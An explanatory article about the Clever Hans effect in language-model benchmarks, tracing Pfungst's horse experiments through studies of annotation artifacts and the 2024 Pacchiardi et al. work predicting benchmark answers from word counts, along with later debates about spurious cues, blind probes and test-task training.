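# Clever Hans in language-model benchmarks: predicting answers from simple text features

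## Clever Hans and what a benchmark score is supposed to show

The Clever Hans effect is success on a test that comes from an incidental cue rather than the ability the test is meant to measure. It is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the questioner. In machine learning, the term covers models that reach the right answer through an accidental regularity in their data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such regularities, equates the effect with a shortcut, a way of reaching the correct answer without the ability under test.

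With language models, the concern is about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on little more than word counts, and on 9 of 19 benchmarks these predicted the correct answers better than chance. Such a classifier cannot reason about law or causes. If it still gets many answers right, a language model might have relied on the same simple features, and its score would then be weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. The investigation of the horse shows why a different kind of test is needed to find out whether language models actually do this.

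### The horse and the controls

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot and appeared to add, multiply, read, spell and know the calendar. He also answered strangers when his master was away, which made deliberate signalling hard to believe. A commission of thirteen men investigated in September 1904 and found no tricks. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), first published in German in 1907, describes them in detail.

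The simplest control was a questioner who did not know the answer. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, placed so that nobody present could read them, and asked the horse to tap the number. Hans got 8% of 49 such trials right, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans gave 3 correct answers out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad day could not explain the difference.

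He then blocked the horse's view with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference. An earlier test with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

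By then Pfungst knew that Hans depended on something visible, and he identified it by watching von Osten. Von Osten leaned slightly forward after asking a question, and his head jerked up barely visibly when the taps reached the right number. A questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers, so the facial expressions often mentioned in later retellings were not necessary. Stopwatch measurements mostly showed that the jerk came before the tapping ended, though the first series with von Osten was ambiguous. In the decisive test, Pfungst produced the movement on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials had similar results.

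Seeing that the questioner's head moved at the right moment proved only that a cue existed. A horse that could really add would have stopped at the same tap, and the head would still have moved. To show that Hans used the cue, Pfungst had to remove it, or set it against the correct answer and see which of the two the horse followed. Similarly, someone who finds that the word "not" tends to go with one answer has found a cue that a model could exploit, but they have to remove or change the cue to show that a particular model does exploit it.

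### Items, labels and probes

Each item in a multiple-choice benchmark has a question, answer options, and a label, which is the answer the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The label may be "yes", "no", or a category such as "entailment". A model's score is usually the share of items on which its answer matches the label. Guessing randomly between two options scores about 50%, and if one label is more common than the others, always choosing it scores somewhat higher. Anyone claiming that a method works has to compare its score with these baselines.

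In a benchmark, the counterpart of the questioner's head movement is a surface cue. This is a feature of the wording, such as a particular word or the length of the text, that correlates with the label but is not what the benchmark is meant to test. Researchers usually describe wording by n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text). The sentence "the horse can count" contains four unigrams, which are its single words, and three bigrams, "the horse", "horse can" and "can count". A list of how often each n-gram occurs keeps so little of a sentence's structure that nobody could follow an argument from it.

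To find out whether the list is nonetheless enough to predict the labels, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new ones to categories. They train it on one part of the benchmark and score it on another part, the held-out test set. They keep the two parts separate because a classifier with thousands of n-grams can fit its training items almost perfectly, including any coincidences in them. If it also does well on the held-out items, it has learned a pattern that holds across the benchmark. A classifier that is deliberately given limited information about the items for this purpose is called a probe.

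### Internal and construct validity

Pacchiardi and colleagues present their finding as a threat to internal validity, the degree to which a score is explained by the tested ability rather than a confounding factor. In one of their examples, older people score higher on a vocabulary-based intelligence test because they have met more words, whether or not they are more intelligent. The confounding factor in that example is a trait of the people taking the test, whereas surface cues are in the test items.

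Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability it is named for, and it requires internal validity. If word patterns can account for a high score on a set of legal questions, the score alone cannot establish legal reasoning. Internal validity does not guarantee construct validity, however. A set of syllogisms with no usable cues might still be a poor measure of reasoning in general, because reasoning involves more than syllogisms.

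Under the paper's strict standard, features of one or two words should not predict the answer at all in a fully controlled benchmark. But some words may predict the answer for good reasons. Benjamin Heinzerling, a language researcher, made the general point in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) that a good learner ought to pick up a pattern that matches the goal of the task, and that such a pattern becomes a shortcut only when it is not what the testers care about. So a successful probe is a reason to check which features predicted the answer. It is hard to imagine a good reason for the word "not" or the length of a sentence to do so.

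### Single-word cues in older benchmarks, 2018 and 2019

The models in this history were far weaker than today's, and most were trained on the benchmark's own training items before being tested. The best-known early case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) makes a second (the hypothesis) true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). The makers of the SNLI benchmark paid online workers to read a premise and write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it got about 53%,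 compared with 35%.

The workers had habits in how they wrote hypotheses, such as using negation to contradict the premise. Given a premise about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote a contradiction saying that she was not taking money for her sticks, and a neutral sentence saying that she sold them to help provide for her family. Words like "nobody" and "no" therefore pointed to contradiction. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be long and entailed ones short, so length helped predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those the classifier had got right and those it had missed. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93% on the items the classifier had got right and 73% on those it had missed. The gap is consistent with the models using these cues, but it would also appear if items with obvious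 wording were simply easier, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, came closer to what Pfungst did. Each item in their benchmark gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants (background assumptions), only one of which makes the reason support the claim. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. To find the source of this score, Niven and Kao measured single words in two ways. Coverage is the share of items in which the word occurs in only one of the two options. Productivity is the share of those items in which the option with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. Choosing the warrant with "not" whenever only one had it, and guessing otherwise, would score about 57% on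 the whole benchmark but only about 52% on the test portion, where the cue was weaker. When trained and tested on the warrants alone, BERT scored 71% on the test portion, so it was using more than this one word.

Niven and Kao then added a twin of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each warrant was now right once and wrong once, so no word in the warrants could favour either answer. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance level. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Training on the mirrored items lifted it above chance again, which they attribute to further regularities that span claims and warrants and that balancing the warrants alone can leave in place.

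The third case is COPA, a benchmark of everyday causal reasoning in which the model reads about an event and chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) noted that the word "a" occurred in just one of the two options in 106 of 500 training items, and that this option was correct 57.5% of the time. Choosing the option with "a" and guessing on the other items would get only about 258 items right, compared with 250 from guessing on all of them. But other words were also associated with right or wrong answers. When "the" occurred in just one option, that option was wrong 61% of the time. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, averaged 59.6% when given only the options. BERT scored 83.9% on the items that this options-only model got right and 71.9% on the rest.

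Kavumba and colleagues next wrote a mirrored version of every training item, with a new premise that made the other option correct, and trained BERT on the balanced set. Its overall score on the original test fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 74.5%, and the gap between the two groups of items nearly disappeared. BERT had relied on the cues when they were available but could do a fair part of the task without them, whereas Hans could not answer at all without his cue. Showing that a model uses a shortcut therefore does not show that it lacks the ability, which is better judged by how much its score drops once the cue is removed.

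A model may not rely on a cue even when the cue is strong. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet dropped to about 35%, the rate for always choosing the most common label, although the 2018 classifier had got more than half of the items right from the hypotheses alone. An older type of network scored 45%. The paper takes this as a sign that the newer models did not exploit the cues. That is plausible, but a hypothesis without a premise is an odd input for a model trained on pairs, and the same models might weigh the cues differently when both sentences are present.

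### What the 2024 paper set out to add

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Marko Tešić, who contributed equally to the paper, work at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as do Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo. Cheke also belongs to Cambridge's Department of Psychology, and Hernández-Orallo to the Universitat Politècnica de València. Their paper appears to have remained a preprint. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, records only the 2024 version, and ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning publications, does not list it among Pacchiardi's. The paper argues partly by comparison with animal research, where experimenters often wear opaque goggles or play recorded commands to avoid giving the answer away. The four write that AI researchers have begun to vary and balance test items systematically only in recent years.

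Earlier work had mostly examined one word at a time, and mostly in benchmarks for older models. Pacchiardi and colleagues let their classifiers combine many unigrams and bigrams, reasoning that large language models have ample capacity to pick up such combinations. The 2018 classifier had already used words and bigrams together, so their larger step was to study nineteen benchmarks that researchers use for large language models, on subjects from moral judgement to corporate lobbying.

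The paper separates two questions. The first is how well combinations of simple cues predict the labels, which a probe and a held-out test set can measure. The second is whether language models rely on those cues when they answer correctly. BERT could have learned to do so because it was trained on items from the same benchmark, where the presence of "not" or "a" helped predict the answer. A large language model usually answers without such training. It could still have learned the cues if benchmark items leaked into its training text or if its developers tuned it on similar questions, but a probe's success is not evidence that either happened.

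## Predicting benchmark answers from word counts

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained and tested their probes the same way on all nineteen benchmarks. The second half of their study compares the classifier's answers with those of language models, so they used benchmarks that already had model answers to individual items or that they could give to OpenAI's models themselves. The nineteen benchmarks are varied but not a random sample, so the share that proved predictable is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

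### The nineteen benchmarks

| Type | Benchmarks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Abercrombie, Corporate Lobbying, Function of Decision Section, International Citizenship Questions, PROA | Is this bill relevant to this company? |
| Logic | ProntoQA, Formal Fallacies, NeuBAROCO, bAbI task 16, Fantasy Reasoning | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? |
| Natural language inference | ANLI, WANLI, SpaceNLI | Does the first sentence make the second true, make it false, or leave it open? |
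| Causal and moral judgement | CLadder, Causal Judgment, Moral Permissibility | Did this event cause that one? |
| Everyday knowledge and language | CommonsenseQA 2.0, ART, Metaphor Boolean | Is this a correct paraphrase of the metaphor? |

The five legal benchmarks come from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Another five (Formal Fallacies, Fantasy Reasoning, Causal Judgment, Moral Permissibility and Metaphor Boolean) come from BIG-Bench, a large collection to which hundreds of researchers contributed. Programs generated the items in ProntoQA and CLadder, and a language model drafted those in WANLI before people revised and labelled them. For ANLI, people were asked to write items that language models of the time would get wrong.

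### From word counts to a prediction

A classifier needs numbers as input, so Pacchiardi and colleagues first converted the text of each item into a list of numbers, in thirteen different ways. Twelve use n-gram counts, covering every combination of three choices: unigrams alone or unigrams plus bigrams; whole words or the tokens of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model; and three ways of counting, one of which is how often the n-gram occurs. The thirteenth uses measures of readability and vocabulary variety.

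The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest there is. For a benchmark with the labels "yes" and "no", it gives each feature a weight and adds everything up:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ might be the number of times "not" occurs in the item, w₁ the weight for "not", and b a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a probability of "yes". If the weight for "not" is 0.7, each additional "not" roughly doubles the odds of "yes". With three or more labels, the classifier computes one sum per label and picks the label with the highest sum.

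Because the model only adds up the contributions of individual words, it can't learn that one word matters only when another is present. In Corporate Lobbying, it can learn that bills about drug prices are often relevant to the companies in the benchmark, but not that such a bill matters to a drug company and not to a railway. The counts also don't record where in the item a word occurs. ART asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and the label is the position of the right one. The probe could barely detect a word that favours whichever explanation contains it, as "a" did in COPA, so a poor result on ART would not show that its options are free of cues.

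A benchmark may contain thousands of different n-grams, more than it has items, so training includes a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of useful n-grams. An L2 penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights and shrinks them all without removing many. For each benchmark, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained predictors with different combinations of features and penalty on one part of the items, chose the most accurate one on a second part (the validation set), and scored it on a third (the test set). Because they compared so many predictors, the best one's validation accuracy is partly due to luck, and testing it on separate items removes this bias from the reported result.

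### Correcting for chance

Accuracy alone is hard to compare across benchmarks, because the score from guessing differs between them. The paper therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between predictions and labels after correcting for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the classifier's accuracy, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the classifier's improvement over chance, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. On a balanced two-choice benchmark, 80% accuracy gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. On a balanced three-choice benchmark, 73.3% accuracy gives the same kappa. The 2018 classifier that was given only the hypotheses of SNLI had 67% accuracy on three almost equally common labels, so its kappa would be about 0.5.

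If the labels are unbalanced, kappa depends on how "chance" is defined. Suppose 70% of the labels are "no" and a classifier always answers "no", having learned only which label is more common. Under the standard definition, p_e is the sum, over all labels, of each label's share of the predictions times its share of the correct answers. That gives 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, the same as the accuracy, so kappa is 0. But if chance means a coin flip, p_e is 0.5 and the same classifier gets a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

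Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the correction as one for random guessing, which fits either definition, but they cite a textbook treatment of Cohen's kappa, so the standard definition is more likely. The difference matters because they count a benchmark as predictable when kappa exceeds 0.2. Under the coin-flip definition, any two-label benchmark where one label makes up more than 60% of the items would pass that threshold, even if none of its words helped predict the answer.

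### Nine benchmarks above the threshold

Kappa on the test set was above 0.2 for 9 of the 19 benchmarks. Most of the nine showed what the paper calls fair to moderate agreement, and kappa was above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying and SpaceNLI. These values are high for a classifier that, when it uses only single words, cannot distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog".

The validation step selected the readability and vocabulary measures over n-grams for nine of the nineteen benchmarks, including WANLI, Moral Permissibility and Metaphor Boolean. (The number of predictable benchmarks is also nine, but that is a separate count.) These measures may still have predicted the labels poorly, because the validation step selects a set even when no features help, and a short list of measures is less likely to fit coincidences than a list of thousands of n-grams. For SpaceNLI and NeuBAROCO,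 the validation step selected unigrams plus bigrams of whole words with an L1 penalty.

The threshold of 0.2 is a convention borrowed from a 1977 scale for agreement between human observers, and it does not depend on the size of the test set. Some of the benchmarks have as few as 95 items. If a third of those are held out, the test set has about 30 items, and with two balanced labels, random guessing gets at least 19 of 30 right one time in ten, which gives a kappa above 0.2. In a test set of 1,000 items, 55% accuracy would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the benchmark would still be classed as unpredictable because its kappa would be only 0.1. So a few of the nine benchmarks above the threshold could be there by chance, and some of the ten below it may contain weak but real cues. Chance is a much less likely explanation for values above 0.6.

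SpaceNLI's high value may also come from repeated sentence patterns. Its makers wrote a limited set of patterns, gave each one a label, and generated many items from each by changing the nouns. A random split puts items from the same pattern into both the training and the test set. The classifier may then identify a pattern by its prepositions and predict the label that pattern had in training. This would still be a shortcut, but a language model could use it only if it had learned the patterns and their labels. Holding out whole patterns for the test set would show how much of the result depends on this shortcut.

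Pacchiardi and colleagues found no sign that language models score higher on more predictable benchmarks. This is weak evidence that models don't rely on the cues, because a benchmark with strong cues may also contain harder questions. Comparing a model's scores on predictable and unpredictable items within the same benchmark avoids that problem but has others.

### When a predictive word is a shortcut

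In Corporate Lobbying, a word that predicts the answer may be good evidence for it, because a bill's vocabulary bears on whether the bill is relevant to a company. For example, a lawyer could tell from the title that a bill renaming a post office is irrelevant to nearly every business, and if the classifier learned this, it learned something true about bills.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label, so every label is equally common among the items that contain a given word. They argue that tests of language understanding should have this property because meaning comes from how words combine. For example, film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review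 by that word alone. In their view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, whatever produced it. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews.

They also worked out why real benchmarks fall short of this standard. Imagine a writer who draws items from a perfectly balanced supply but discards a negative item containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining items with that word, the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − r). Even a slight reluctance of r = 0.1 raises it from 50% to 52.6%. Collecting more items in the same way does not reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

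z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share without bias, and n the number of occurrences. A share of 52.6% gives a z of about 0.5 with 100 occurrences, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 5.3 with 10,000.

This test, applied to SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, found far more cues than earlier work, which had looked for words with extreme associations. "For" and "to" pointed to neutral hypotheses, and "there" and "near" to entailment. Small biases in common words also affected a trained model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. It assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak.

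Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the strict view treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" go with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein therefore proposes a causal test of whether changing only the word would change the correct label. The correlation for "pizza", which fails this test, is unlikely to hold among people who prefer sushi, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" for food they dislike.

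Eisenstein used a small artificial grammar to show that a word can meet either criterion without meeting the other. If 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. In another set, half of the positive sentences contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label in this set, but swapping "was" with "wasn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses it. Such a perfectly balanced set is very unlikely to occur naturally, so almost every word in a real benchmark will be somewhat informative. Eisenstein concludes that a cue must correlate with the label to be spurious, but that correlation is not sufficient, and only knowledge of the task can determine whether a correlated cue is spurious.

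His test is more useful than the strict one for deciding which words to worry about, but it doesn't single out negation, the best-known cue. Adding "not" to a sentence usually changes its meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from those that, like negation, help determine the label but don't determine it alone. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model would be wrong either to ignore such a feature or to rely on it alone.

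The strict view also lacks a clear stopping point. According to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so these should count as spurious too. Pacchiardi and colleagues stop at two words, but a long enough combination is the whole item, which ought to determine the answer.

In Corporate Lobbying, a word like "pharmaceutical" passes Eisenstein's test, because replacing it could change which companies the bill concerns. The benchmark may still be a poor test of legal reasoning. If adding up word weights gets most items right, a model needs to do little more than notice a bill's subject to score high, whether or not the words count as spurious. The strict standard is therefore reasonable for a benchmark presented as a test of complex reasoning, but too demanding as a definition of a defective cue.

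Sometimes the way a benchmark was made makes its answers predictable. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 27 features, such as length and punctuation, in benchmarks for telling machine-written text from human writing. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) did much the same with six features for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The detector study treats differences in style as evidence a detector should use, but not traces of how researchers collected and processed the texts. Neutralising four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes) lowered the regression's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

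### Patterns in the test set and prior knowledge

Legitimacy is easier to judge when a probe lacks information that the task requires, as in the 2018 test on SNLI. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, extended the idea to benchmarks that ask questions about images and videos. Their probe receives the question and answer options but not the image or video, so it produces any correct answers without the visual understanding that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

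Brown and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2-7B, as their probe. A logistic regression starts with no information about the world, so any accuracy above chance comes from the benchmark's own items. Qwen2-7B, however, may already have learned from its earlier training how tall a refrigerator usually is. Brown and colleagues therefore scored the model before and after training it on the benchmark, and took the difference as what it had learned from the benchmark.

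Brown and colleagues train the model on the test set itself, because many such benchmarks have no other items. They use cross-validation so that the model never trains on a question before answering it. They divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number is to the right one.

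| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial layout in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects, with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, which leaves some obvious patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. Several questions can concern the same room, so Brown and colleagues repeated the VSI-Bench test with all questions about a room kept in the same part. The gain fell only from 17.9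 to 17.0 points, so the model had mostly learned patterns that hold across rooms.

On MMMU, by contrast, training Qwen2-7B added almost nothing to its score, yet GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from GPT-4o's earlier training. That is as serious a problem for a test of vision as a lopsided set of answers, but rebalancing the answers would not fix it, because the model would still have the knowledge. The gain from training was near zero when measured by averaging probabilities, but it was 5.4 points when measured by how often Qwen2-7B's first choice was correct. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, so a small gain is only a lower limit on what a model could learn.

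Brown and colleagues also used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. For a model trained on similar questions, this lowered the score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and increased the gain from seeing the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing as many questions at random left the gain at 12.4 points. An automated procedure that repeatedly removes the most predictable questions increased the gain to between 14.1 and 14.7 points at the same removal rate. On MMMU, this kind of pruning did no better than random removal.

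## Do language models rely on these cues?

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that language models rely on these cues. They split each benchmark's test items into predictable items, which their best classifier labeled correctly, and unpredictable items, which it labeled incorrectly, then scored language models on each group. A model that follows the same cues as the classifier should do better on the predictable items, because the cues lead to wrong answers on the others. Gururangan and colleagues found such a gap on SNLI in 2018, but the models they tested had been trained on SNLI items.

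### Scores on predictable and unpredictable items

The study covers 44 models from 11 companies. OpenAI's 18 range from the original GPT-3 models to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and the others include Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. All the models predate 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The study uses at least a dozen benchmarks for each OpenAI model, but for most other companies' models it uses only the five legal tasks, for which another project had already published the models' answers.

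Pacchiardi and colleagues first plotted the gap between the two groups for each pairing of model and benchmark. Benchmarks with strong cues were most common among the pairings where the model scored above chance and did better on the predictable items, as one would expect if models used the cues. But some models had no gap on benchmarks with strong cues, and others had a large gap on benchmarks where the classifier did little better than chance. When the classifier does that poorly, its correct answers are mostly luck, so the gap probably is too. The paper concludes that models do not rely on these cues consistently.

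For the statistical tests, Pacchiardi and colleagues kept only the benchmarks on which the classifier's kappa was above 0.2. They ran a one-sided paired t-test for each family. This test uses the difference between a model's two scores, so the model's overall ability cancels out, and it counts only differences in the expected direction. With eleven independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 43% of the time. They therefore adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of positive results that are false.

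| Family | Models | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| OpenAI | 18 | 0.011 | 0.059 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0.027 | 0.089 |
| Writer | 2 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Aleph Alpha | 3 | 0.108 | 0.199 |
| 01-AI, Google, TII, AI21 Labs, Cohere | 2 each | 0.336 to 0.682 | 0.528 to 0.682 |

(These counts add up to 43 models, one fewer than the paper's total.) No adjusted p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper describes the four p-values below 0.1 as moderate evidence and the next two as weaker evidence.

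Many families had just two models and five benchmarks, so the tests could easily have missed a real gap. The p-values may also be too low, because the models in a family answered the same items. If the predictable items in a small benchmark happen to be easy, every model in the family will show a gap. Eighteen OpenAI models therefore provide much less evidence than eighteen independent observations would.

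### Other explanations for a gap

The study by Pacchiardi and colleagues is observational. Unlike Pfungst, who blocked the horse's view, they did not remove or change any cue. They say that only an experiment could settle whether the models rely on n-grams.

Models may score higher on the predictable items simply because those items are easier. A bill that renames a post office, for example, is easy both for a model that reads it properly and for a word-counting classifier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this explanation because only some model families showed a detectable gap, whereas easier items should be easier for all models. But easier items produce a gap only in models of middling ability. Such a model might get 90% of the predictable items right and 70% of the others. A model too weak to solve even the easy ones would guess and score about 50% on both groups, and a model that had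 mastered the task would score near 100% on both.

The reply is stronger when two families took the same test. Writer and Cohere each had two models and the same five legal tasks, but their adjusted p-values were 0.089 and 0.682. If the predictable items were merely easier, Cohere's models should have benefited too, unless they were too weak. Ruling that out would require showing that they scored well above chance on the predictable items. Even then, the difference in p-values would not establish that the two families' gaps differ, especially with only two models each.

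A gap can also come from label frequency. Suppose 70 of 100 items are labeled "yes", and the classifier gets 68 of these right but only 8 of the 30 "no" items. Its kappa is about 0.29, so this benchmark would have stayed in the analysis. Suppose also that a model ignores the text and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time.

| Group | "Yes" items | "No" items | Expected correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
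| Predictable | 68 | 8 | 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 8 = 50 | 66% |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 22 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 22 = 8 | 33% |

The model has a gap of 33 percentage points without using any of the items' words. The gap arises because the classifier mostly answers "yes", so nearly all the "yes" items are in the predictable group.

Cohen's kappa, under its standard definition, would correct this. In each group, the model scores exactly what its mix of answers would produce by chance, so its kappa is 0 in both. Raw accuracy would not correct it, and neither would a kappa that defines chance as a coin flip. It is unclear which measure the t-tests used. The paper plots the models' scores on the two groups in kappa but describes the tests as comparing "accuracy", and the plot's caption also uses "accuracy" to mean kappa.

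Even the standard kappa only partly corrects for the two groups' different mixes of labels. A model that gets 80% of the "yes" items and 80% of the "no" items right in both groups would have a kappa of 0.36 on the predictable items and 0.31 on the others. Comparing predictable and unpredictable items that have the same label would be safer, but this example has only two unpredictable "yes" items, so such a comparison would need a much larger benchmark.

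### How a model could learn which way a cue points

Unlike the classifier, a language model usually has not been trained on the benchmark's labelled items, so it would have to learn from another source which words predict which answers.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark items in a model's training text, could produce a gap in accuracy between predictable and unpredictable items only if the model had picked up the general pattern without remembering each answer. A model that had memorised the items could recall the answers directly and would do equally well on both kinds.

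A model could also learn the cues from the prompt, which often includes a few solved examples. It can learn from five examples what form the answers take and perhaps which label is common. It can hardly learn the weights of hundreds of words from so few, though it might from a prompt with hundreds of examples.

The third is training on similar tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to its training text. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items themselves. They compared 56 models that had not been tuned for chat or instructions after their general training. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November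 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that they had scored higher mainly because they had already been trained more on such tasks.

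Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because the newer models' advantage depended on the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), usually score each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage on the same questions.

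This practice may have taught the models only how to answer in the required format, or it may also have taught them to recognise habits that question writers share, such as using negation in false statements. A model that had practised on SNLI could apply that cue to ANLI or WANLI, which have the same three labels. To learn from other benchmarks which words mark a relevant bill in Corporate Lobbying, it would have had to learn something true about bills and companies.

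### The exchange over TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version put one right answer among several wrong ones. Criticism by Turner and Kurzeja led to a new version in January 2025, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025).

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that two simple rules are often enough to pick the right answer without seeing the question. The first is to discard any option that implies another one. For example, the options might be that water cannot become wine, that miracles can turn it into wine, that Jesus turned it into wine, and that it can become wine. If either religious option were right, the last one would be too. Only one option can be right, so both religious options must be wrong. The second rule is to pick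 the odd one out. If several options describe falling into a lake or drowning and another is that nothing happens, "nothing happens" is the right answer.

Turner applied the rules by hand to 256 questions, and at least one rule helped with all but 37 of them. Using whichever rule left fewer options and guessing among those would score 79.6% in theory, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in how Turner had applied the first rule, so the 79.6% may be slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scored about 67% when it applied the rules without seeing the question.

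Answer length is an even simpler cue in HaluEval, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether an answer is made up. In its question-answering part, calling every answer longer than 27 characters made up is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% there, so it cannot have been relying much on length, even though it was shown the answers.

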